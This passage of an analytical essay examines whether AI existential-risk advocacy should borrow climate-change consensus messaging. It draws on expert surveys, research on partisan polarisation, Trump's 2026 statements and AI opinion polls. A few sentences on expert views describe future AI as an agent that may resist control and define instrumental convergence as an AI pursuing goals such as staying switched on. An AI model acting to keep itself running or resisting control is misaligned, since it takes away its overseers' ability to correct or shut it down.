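Advocates most often quote numbers from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One version of its main question asked how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

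A small invented panel shows how all of these can be true together. Suppose ten researchers give these estimates, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 90

| Statistic | Calculation | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle two answers are both 5 | 5% | "Typical AI researcher sees 1-in-20 risk of catastrophe" |
| Mean | 162 ÷ 10 | 16.2% | "AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at about one in six" |
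| Share giving at least 10% | 4 of 10 people | 40% | "Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe" |

The 90% answer accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the mean drops to 8%, but the median stays at 5%. A skeptic could use the same data to write that most AI researchers put the risk below 10%.

Only the third statistic, like the 97% figure, measures how many people accept a particular claim, and those who do are a minority, or at most about half. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nevertheless asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, citing as evidence that 38% gave at least a 10% chance. The assertion could be true, since someone who gave 5% might well agree that the threat is significant, but the 38% figure doesn't establish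 it.

### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had written conference papers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of the 1,090 people emailed, 111 responded. Among them, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. A large majority for "concern" can therefore include many people who think the risks are overstated.

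Respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may resist control. Those who saw it as a tool knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% said they knew at most the name of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A third said the same of the AI alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining them.

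That might help, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the sample worked in AI safety, many of them recruited through a single fellowship. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could argue that they are the ones who lack relevant knowledge.

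Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 where Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and there was no control group, so this is weak evidence about the effect of explaining the risk. The results fit Field's advice for newcomers, but they give no reason to expect that the same arguments would lead experts to agree.

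### Measured warming and forecast catastrophe

Much of the difference between the two fields comes from what the experts are judging. The 97% figure is about warming that has already happened and its cause, which scientists can check against a long record. Agreement falls to 88% on whether climate change is a crisis, which calls for more judgment. A catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't exist yet is much harder to judge than either.

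AI researchers do have measured trends, and they can find out quickly when they misjudge them. For example, the testing organization METR found that in April 2026, AI models could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take human experts about 1.5 hours. The median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

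The same experts' longer forecasts are far less definite. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree that AI had come to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2100. If that did happen, the median expert's best guess for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Forecasting catastrophe also requires guessing how such systems would behave and whether people could control them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates of the danger ranging from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

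None of this makes the danger small. A 5% chance of human extinction would justify very expensive precautions, and governments don't normally wait for 97% agreement before preparing for a pandemic. But that argument depends on how much is at stake, so advocates can make it without claiming that experts agree.

### The one-sentence statement

The most famous attempt at a consensus message on AI contained no numbers. In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls reducing the danger of human extinction from AI a "global priority", to be ranked with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention climate change. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

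Signing didn't commit anyone to a probability, a date, an account of how extinction would happen, or a policy. One signatory could favor banning more powerful models while another was racing to build them. This vagueness was useful because the center wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a longer text would probably have lost signatures. The list was evidence that credible people take extinction seriously. It can't show what share of the field does, because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign or never heard of the statement, whereas Cook's team counted the papers on both sides.

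*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed that July, is more definite. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But it asks only for the ability to slow down, and doesn't say that anyone should use it yet.

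### Which claims are accurate?

An advocate who wants to cite expert opinion today could accurately say any of the following:

- In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.
- In a small 2025 survey, about three-quarters of AI experts said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
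- At least half of the experts on a 2026 forecasting panel thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a disaster by 2050 that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. (Their median estimate was 62%.)
- More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November.

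"Experts agree that AI will probably wipe us out" is false, and so is "AI researchers aren't worried about extinction".

It is less clear whether the accurate claims would persuade anyone, because a consensus message works by correcting an underestimate. The forecast of a disaster by 2050 looks like the best candidate, since members of the public gave it only a 35% chance. There is less to correct on extinction, because 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Some of them may overestimate how alarmed experts are, and telling them that the median researcher said 5% could make them worry less.

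## How did climate change become partisan, and could AI risk follow?

Kahan's objection, that people judge experts by group loyalty, only applies once the groups have taken sides. American Democrats and Republicans hadn't done so in 1990, when they worried about global warming almost equally. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said human activity was the main cause of warming. If climate advocates caused this split by the way they talked, AI safety advocates should avoid talking like them, but if something else caused it, dropping the climate comparison may not help much.

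### How the gap grew

*A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compares Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. Guber combined each person's answers into a score from 0 to 18. In 1990, a liberal Democrat typically scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The difference was about 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. By then, global warming divided the parties more than any other national problem in the survey, including health care and illegal immigration.

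The table follows a single Gallup question, whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and the 2026 figures from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) | Political context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 | Debate over the Kyoto Protocol |
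| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 | Start of George W. Bush's presidency |
| 2006 | 45% | 70% | 25 | Just before the release of Al Gore's film |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 | After Gore and the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 | Fight over climate legislation under Barack Obama |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 | Obama's last year |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 | Donald Trump's second term |

(Dunlap, in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*, gives slightly different figures for 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, but the gap is tiny either way.)

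Between 2001 and 2026, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity for warming fell by 24 percentage points, while the share of Democrats who did rose by 18. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87% of Democrats think the federal government does too little about climate change, compared with 31% of Republicans.

Politicians split over the environment before the public did. According to Guber, environmental votes in Congress had long followed party lines at a time when party was a very weak predictor of an ordinary voter's concern for the environment. The gap in Congress also widened. Dunlap and colleagues show that Republicans' environmental voting scores were modestly lower than Democrats' in 1970 and had fallen close to zero by 2015.

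### Elite cues and Al Gore

That order of events fits the theory of *elite cues*. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or trusted commentator from which supporters learn their side's position. Few voters can evaluate a climate model, so many of them rely on people they already trust.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested this theory with nearly 200 opinion polls. They measured climate skepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014, and for each quarter from 2001, and used software to find possible causes in news coverage. Skepticism moved with cues from party leaders, and Democrats' cues mattered most, even for Republicans' opinions. Merkley and Stecula call this a backlash, in which Republican voters heard Democrats urging action on climate change and concluded that the cause belonged to the other side.

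Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, since a correlation over time can't rule out that some other event drove both the coverage and the skepticism. The experiment also supported the theory, though the sample wasn't representative because they recruited participants through an online labor marketplace.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that the amount of news conservatives consumed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, news consumption should have mattered about equally in both cases.

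The first signs of division appeared in 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty. Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming* surveyed 688 adults before that fall's debate and another 725 after it. Guber reports that overall opinion barely changed, but Democrats and Republicans had begun to diverge as people followed the leaders they trusted. Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh were attacking both the evidence for warming and the proposals to cut emissions, and Gallup also describes a vigorous conservative campaign against then Vice President Gore.

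Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* can't have started the split, although many people blame him in particular because it made a Democratic presidential candidate the public face of climate change. The film reached cinemas in May 2006, and Gallup had already measured a 25-point gap that March. A year later the gap was 24 points. Guber finds it "tempting to suggest" that activists like Gore emboldened the opposition. The big drop among Republicans came between 2008 and 2010, when their share fell from 42% to 29%. By then Obama was president, Congress was debating a climate bill, and a deep recession had probably reduced concern in both parties.

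Gore's many years of speaking about climate as a prominent Democrat could still have mattered. But in that case his statements were one elite cue among many, and another Democrat might have had much the same effect.

### Industry-funded doubt

Another explanation is that companies with a stake in fossil fuels paid to create doubt. The sociologist Robert Brulle found that 91 American organizations that opposed climate action between 2003 and 2010 had a combined income of about $900 million a year. Many of them also worked on other subjects, so only part of this money went to climate. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes found that ExxonMobil acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused in about 80% of its internal documents but in only 12% of its paid newspaper editorials. It expressed doubt in 81% of those editorials.

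Dunlap and colleagues describe a network of fossil fuel companies, business groups, conservative think tanks and media, and a small number of dissenting scientists. News outlets helped this network by giving space to "both sides." In 2009, groups in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, turned some of the anger at the Obama administration against climate legislation.

This is strong evidence that the campaign existed and that at least one company knew better. It is weaker evidence of how many minds the campaign changed, because neither an organization's income nor an advertisement's wording measures that. The money also doesn't explain by itself why doubt took hold among Republicans rather than everyone. It probably worked partly by paying for elite cues from Republican politicians and conservative commentators. But the industry explanation doesn't predict Merkley and Stecula's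 finding that Democrats' cues mattered most.

### Dislike of the remedies

*Solution aversion* means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the policies proposed to solve it. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested the idea in four studies. In one, people read an IPCC statement about warming along with a proposed solution. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted that the world would warm as much as scientists expected when the solution was taxation or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market.

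Liberals can react the same way. In the fourth study, which was about crime, supporters of gun control became more skeptical of the problem when the solution conflicted with their views.

The proposed solution may itself be a party cue. A carbon tax sounds like something a Democrat would propose, so Republicans may have been reacting to the imagined messenger. Campbell disagrees, telling VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership". The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, but either way, advocates who pair a warning with an unwelcome remedy lose people who might have accepted the warning alone.

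### Cultural identity

Kahan argues that beliefs about climate change became signs of group membership. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but holding an opinion the group rejects can make friends and colleagues lose respect for that person. It therefore makes sense for individuals to believe what their group believes.

In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that people with the best science and mathematics scores were the most divided over climate change. Better scores went with less concern among people who valued hierarchy and individualism, and with slightly more among people who valued equality and community. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) found a similar pattern in ten years of Gallup polls. Education made liberals and Democrats more likely to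 accept the scientific consensus, but its effect on conservatives and Republicans was weaker or negative.

Knowledge therefore doesn't end the division, so explaining AI risk better may not prevent partisanship. But identity alone doesn't explain the division either, because Republicans in 1990 had much the same values and no distinctive view of global warming. They had to learn which view went with being a Republican. This fits Guber's data from 2010, when Republicans who said they understood global warming well worried less than Republicans who said they didn't, while Democrats who said they understood it well worried more than other Democrats.

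Kahan used two vaccines to show that how a subject is introduced to the public can matter more than the subject itself. The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines both protect against sexually transmitted infections. The hepatitis B vaccine became routine in the United States without much controversy, but the HPV vaccine was introduced amid a manufacturer's campaign to make it compulsory for schoolgirls and became the subject of a political fight.

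If the elite-cue, Gore or identity explanation is right, communication is largely to blame, since each depends on who speaks and what the audience takes the message to signify. Under solution aversion, better wording doesn't help unless the policy changes too. If the industry explanation is right, opponents are to blame, and climate scientists would have faced the same campaign even with flawless messages. The evidence seems strongest for elite cues as the immediate cause, with industry money and unpopular remedies helping to explain why Republican leaders sent them.

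### Did the IPCC make things worse?

People who work on catastrophic risks disagree about whether an IPCC-like body would contribute to making their subject partisan. Those who worry that it would are concerned about what the IPCC represents rather than its conduct. Many voters resent international institutions and scientific authority, so a demand that begins with "the world's experts have concluded" gives populist politicians an easy target.

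Defenders reply that the IPCC was a victim of polarization, not a cause. They argue that opponents of climate policy would have fought just as hard without it, and that many skeptics say they accept its main findings in order to seem reasonable. Defenders also point to the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, which was founded in 2012 with a similar structure and hasn't made biodiversity partisan. The worriers answer that hardly anyone in American politics cares enough about biodiversity to fight over it.

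The dates favor the defenders on the historical question. The IPCC had published two full assessments by 1995, yet the gap in Gallup's 1997 poll was only 4 points. Campbell and Kay's experiment is also mildly reassuring, since 55% of Republicans accepted an IPCC statement when the remedy suited them. (The experiment had no version without the IPCC's name, so it doesn't show whether the name cost anything.)

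The worriers have a stronger case today. Trump has ordered the United States out of the IPCC, and the US voted against the UN AI panel's members. In February 2026, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced "the rejection of global governance" of AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press other large economies not to set up new AI oversight bodies. An IPCC for AI now enters a dispute over international authority that barely existed when the IPCC began.

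A more basic objection is that nobody has proved that polarization blocked climate action. Most countries accept the need to act, and in many of them climate change divides parties much less than in the United States. Emissions still kept rising in plenty of those countries, so cost and the difficulty of replacing energy systems may have mattered more. Even for the United States, Dunlap and colleagues list other proposed reasons why climate legislation failed after 2008, including the recession, Obama's failure to make it a priority, and environmental groups' preference for corporate partners over grassroots support.

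The objection is fair, but it helps AI advocates less than it might seem. Party division can harm a policy even after it passes, because the next government may reverse it, as Trump's has done with much of the climate policy of earlier Democratic administrations. The United States also matters more to AI than to climate. It emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide but is home to most of the leading AI companies. The rest of the world could partly work around a deadlock in Washington on climate, but would find that much harder on AI.

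### Trump's cues on AI

President Trump has already dismissed AI risk and climate change together. On September 14, 2026, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and named himself "the Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared fears of AI taking control to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him presenting himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and attributing efforts to limit the technology to a conspiracy.

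This makes the comparison riskier for advocates than it was in 2023. A Republican who hears that AI risk resembles climate change may now remember that Trump made the same comparison and what he concluded from it.

Earlier statements had tied AI rules to other partisan disputes. *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations* (Bussey, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Trump attacked "Woke AI" along with state-level regulation. The following month he signed an order against varying state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists this order among his achievements and calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

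But Trump's cues have been inconsistent. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing earlier in 2026, he spoke of possibly working with China on AI guardrails. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully.

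Reports differ on what he opposed in that speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) gives the word as "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters to a Republican voter looking for a cue, because only the "globalist" wording leaves room for strict American rules.

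If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats' statements could move Republican voters as much as Trump's do. AI risk still looks less tied to Democrats than climate change did in 2008. Salon's *"Hoax": Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) describes the demands for regulation as coming from both parties, and no Democrat is as closely identified with AI risk as Gore was with climate change. A leading Democratic presidential candidate who suddenly began campaigning on AI risk could change that, even if the candidate was sincere.

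### Platforms, money and remedies

The 2024 Republican platform is closer to the climate pattern. It promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The order included safety-testing requirements for the most powerful models, so the party was already officially treating some AI safety policy as left-wing.

Political spending on AI resembles the fossil fuel campaign in that companies and investors are paying to prevent rules that would cost them money. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and is run by two former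 members of Congress, one Republican and one Democrat.

Two differences make AI risk less likely to become partisan the way climate change did. Both funds support candidates from both parties, so neither gives voters a reason to associate AI safety with one party. And the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly said that the technology could cause human extinction, whereas ExxonMobil ran advertisements questioning whether climate change was a problem at all. A company whose head has said this can still argue that regulation is premature, but it can't easily pay others to call the danger imaginary.

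Solution aversion is probably the cause that advocates can do most about. Several AI proposals borrowed from climate policy, such as permit markets and UN bodies, are the kind of remedy that Republicans disliked for climate change. Hassabis's industry-funded American standards body should provoke less resistance, as might legal liability for damage or security testing to keep models out of foreign hands. These predictions extrapolate from experiments on climate, and winning Republican support for a remedy helps only if the remedy can control the danger.

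### Conservative support for AI rules

Some of the most effective efforts to protect AI rules have come from Republicans. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort, and 17 Republican governors had urged Congress to drop the ban. Texas had passed its own AI law a few weeks earlier. Trump's order against state AI laws put him at odds with many elected Republicans, which rarely happens on climate.

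Religious and family concerns about AI also cross party lines. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, wrote to Trump asking for caution about machines that nobody knows how to control. That September, parents whose children had died or come to harm after using AI chatbots testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Hawley then joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing to ban AI companions for minors. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Obama and Biden, both signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

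A senator who wants to protect teenagers from chatbots may have no interest in slowing frontier research to reduce the risk of extinction. But these alliances mean that Republican voters hear concern about AI from people on their own side, which they rarely did about climate after 2008.

Polls still show a much smaller party gap on AI than on climate, but the climate gap grew from 4 points in 1997 to 34 points in 2008. The parties also had a long record of agreeing on environmental issues before that gap widened, so today's agreement on AI could disappear too.

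### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reactions to the climate comparison differ by party. The argument that the comparison would alienate Republicans therefore rests on research about climate messages and on what politicians and commentators have said about AI.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Some participants would read a short account of AI risk, and others would read the same account with a sentence comparing it to climate change. A third version could compare it to pandemics instead, to check whether any comparison has the same effect. Researchers would then ask participants how concerned they are and how much they support particular policies, and see whether the climate sentence changed Republicans' and Democrats' answers differently.

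The experiment would need a large sample because it would estimate a difference between two differences. Suppose the climate sentence changed the two parties' concern by amounts that differed by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the 97% message's effect on belief in human causes. With *n* people in each combination of party and message, the standard error of this difference is about 2/√*n*. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors, so *n* must be about 3,100, or roughly 12,500 people across two parties and two messages. An experiment with 3,000 people, like Merkley and Stecula's, would reliably detect the difference only if it were about twice as large.

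Even a large experiment would measure only the effect of reading one sentence once. Republicans moved as far as they did on climate after years of hearing from politicians and commentators, so a null result would be weak evidence about what happens if AI risk and climate change appear together in the news for a decade.

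## Do attitudes to AI risk follow party and climate attitudes?

Existing polls can't replace that experiment, but they show how far Americans' views of AI already follow party. Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now more worried on most questions, by margins that run from almost nothing to about 24 points. On climate change, the margin is 54 points or more. It is harder to tell whether the same people worry about both AI and climate change, because party averages don't show that.

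### How the parties traded places

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the share of Republicans was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By 2023, the figures were 46% for Democrats and 59% for Republicans. Republicans' concern then fell while Democrats' kept rising. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the parties were level in June 2025, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans.

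Nobody could have guessed this from the national figure. Pew Research Center (2026) puts it at 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. (The 2021 question used slightly different wording, about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but this probably didn't matter much, since 37% were more concerned that year and 38% the next, under the new wording.)

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break down the June 2026 answers by age but not by party. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% to 55% in a year. Younger voters lean Democratic, so Democrats may well have become more concerned than Republicans on this question too, but that is a guess based on age.

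Pew's questions about trust show a sharper reversal. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026 the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The presidency had passed from Biden to Trump between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration rather than the government's ability to regulate AI. That explanation works less well for opinions of companies. In 2024 the parties were about equally doubtful that US companies would develop AI responsibly (60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats), but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful than Republicans.

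Republicans' and Democrats' views of OpenAI have diverged as well. Axios reported in 2026 that the company's score in the Axios Harris ratings was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, even though that company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. These scores measure opinions of a brand, and someone could admire OpenAI's products while fearing what they might lead to.

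Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI in the spring and summer of 2025, but they already disagreed about who should deal with it. Anderson and Bishop found that in March, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. This disagreement is relevant to anyone advocating an international body for AI.

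### Polls in the fall of 2026

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026 and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had called the risks of AI very serious a week earlier.

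The two polls found party gaps of 22 and 24 points after Trump's "hoax" post, but they don't show that the post caused those gaps. The parties had already differed by as much on AI regulation that spring, and neither poll measured opinion before the post.

Democrats and Republicans still agreed on some aims, including human control of AI and protecting workers. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports that the share was similar in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on minimizing environmental harm.

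Neither party has much of an advantage on AI, though the apparent gap depends on which answers a poll offers. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. When AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party or both equally, 23% preferred the Democrats, 21% preferred the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own side. Many Republicans will evidently back their party on AI if they have to choose, but they don't seem strongly attached to its position.

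A University of Wisconsin survey found much less partisan division. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report asking 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Among Democrats, 48.7% chose one of the top two answers, as did 47.0% of Republicans, and the researchers call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". More Democrats than Republicans supported federal funding for AI research, by 54% to 45%.

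This may differ from the fall 2026 polls because opinion split in the intervening year, or because the surveys asked about things that divide the parties to different degrees. Pew's reversals suggest that some of the difference is real change. Measuring how much the choice of question matters requires a survey that asked the same people several questions at the same time.

### The gap depends on the question

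The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports such a survey, which the University of Pennsylvania ran in June and July 2026 with 1,320 adults. It breaks down the results by party, age and how often people use AI. In the table, the age column compares people under 30 with people 65 and over, and the last column compares people who hadn't used AI in the past month with heavy users. Younger people and non-users were more negative in every row.

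| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) | Age gap | AI-use gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the US over the next 10 years | 41% | 36% | 5 | 17 | 25 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 | 32 | 8 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | 4 | 8 |

A journalist could cite the top row to report that AI isn't a partisan issue, or the bottom row to report that it is.

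Some of these differences could be chance. The survey included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, and it had a design effect of 1.67, which means that weighting the answers left the sample about as informative as a simple random sample 60% of its size. The standard error of the 5-point gap is then roughly

√(1.67 × (0.41 × 0.59 / 643 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 515)) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points, for a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. The true gap on overall harm could therefore be zero. The other three party gaps are at least twice the margin, so they're very unlikely to be flukes.

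Party is also a poor predictor of who expects AI to harm the country. Age and use of AI both matter more, though use is hard to interpret because people who dislike AI presumably avoid it. But party matters far more than age or use for views on regulation, which makes sense if the regulation question partly measures what people think of regulation in general. The environmental question may similarly measure how much people care about the environment, although there the gap between young and old is even larger than the gap between the parties.

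The partisan difference extends beyond government and the environment. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, six in the summer and seven in a survey that spring, and Democrats were more negative in all 13. The gap was 16 points on jobs, 9 on privacy, 9 on children's safety online and 4 on medical research. Attitudes to climate change seem unlikely to explain a 16-point gap on jobs. Democrats seem to be somewhat more pessimistic about AI in general, and more so on subjects where the parties already disagreed.

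### How this compares with climate change

Pew asked whether the government does enough about climate change, and Annenberg asked a similar question about AI. These two questions allow the closest comparison between the subjects. The other climate figures here come from Gallup's 2026 poll.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
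| Federal government does too little about climate change | 87% | 31% | 56 |
| Effects of global warming have already begun | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Democrats gave similar answers on AI and climate change. Republicans were almost twice as likely to want more government action on AI as on climate, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two issues.

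I think this is the most useful polling result for judging the climate comparison, because it shows who could be lost.

Most Republicans already hold the view that advocates of AI regulation want them to have. Telling them that AI is like climate change links a position that most of them accept to one that most of them reject. Most Democrats already accept both, so advocates have less to gain by offering them the comparison. The missing experiment would have to test whether the comparison really would put Republicans off.

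The AI gap is nearly as wide as the climate gap was in 2006, but it doesn't seem to be growing. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the gap on regulation fell from 24 points to 22 and the gap on data centers from 18 to 15, changes small enough to be noise.

### Do the same people worry about both?

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want government action on both climate and AI, but the people who want it on one don't necessarily want it on the other.

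Suppose there are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans who answer exactly as the Pew and Annenberg percentages imply. Among Democrats, 87 want more action on climate and 80 want more on AI. Among Republicans, 31 want more on climate and 58 want more on AI. These totals fix how many people give each answer, but they leave open how many give both. The correlation between two yes-or-no answers is

r = (share giving both − share A × share B) / √(A(1 − A) × B(1 − B)),

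where A is 0.59, the overall share wanting more on climate, and B is 0.69, the overall share wanting more on AI. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two answers always go together, and 0 that they're unrelated.

| Overlap within each party | Democrats wanting both | Republicans wanting both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 67 | 0 | −0.32 |
| What chance would produce | 70 | 18 | 0.14 |
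| As large as possible | 80 | 31 | 0.65 |

The party averages are thus compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one between worry about climate change and worry about AI. They can't show whether the same people hold both worries. If party were the only thing connecting the two views, the correlation would be about 0.14, which is weak.

AP-NORC, YouGov and Pew report the AI results above as party averages. Annenberg's survey has individual answers but no question about climate worry. Its closest question is about AI's effect on the environment, and someone could worry a great deal about warming while thinking AI has little effect on it.

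*Appendix C* of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) covers a survey in which 2,000 American adults rated the likelihood and impact of global risks from a list of 15. The list included failure to address climate change and harmful consequences of AI, but the appendix gives only the average rating for each risk, not the correlation between people's ratings of the two.

The individual answers could still be informative. Each person rated only some of the risks, with 666 people rating climate and 573 rating AI. If the two groups overlapped at random, about 190 people rated both. A sample of that size has a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, but not one of 0.1. The list also included terrorism, large-scale migration and infectious disease. If worries about climate and AI do go together, the ratings of these other risks would help to show why.

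### General worry or shared ideology?

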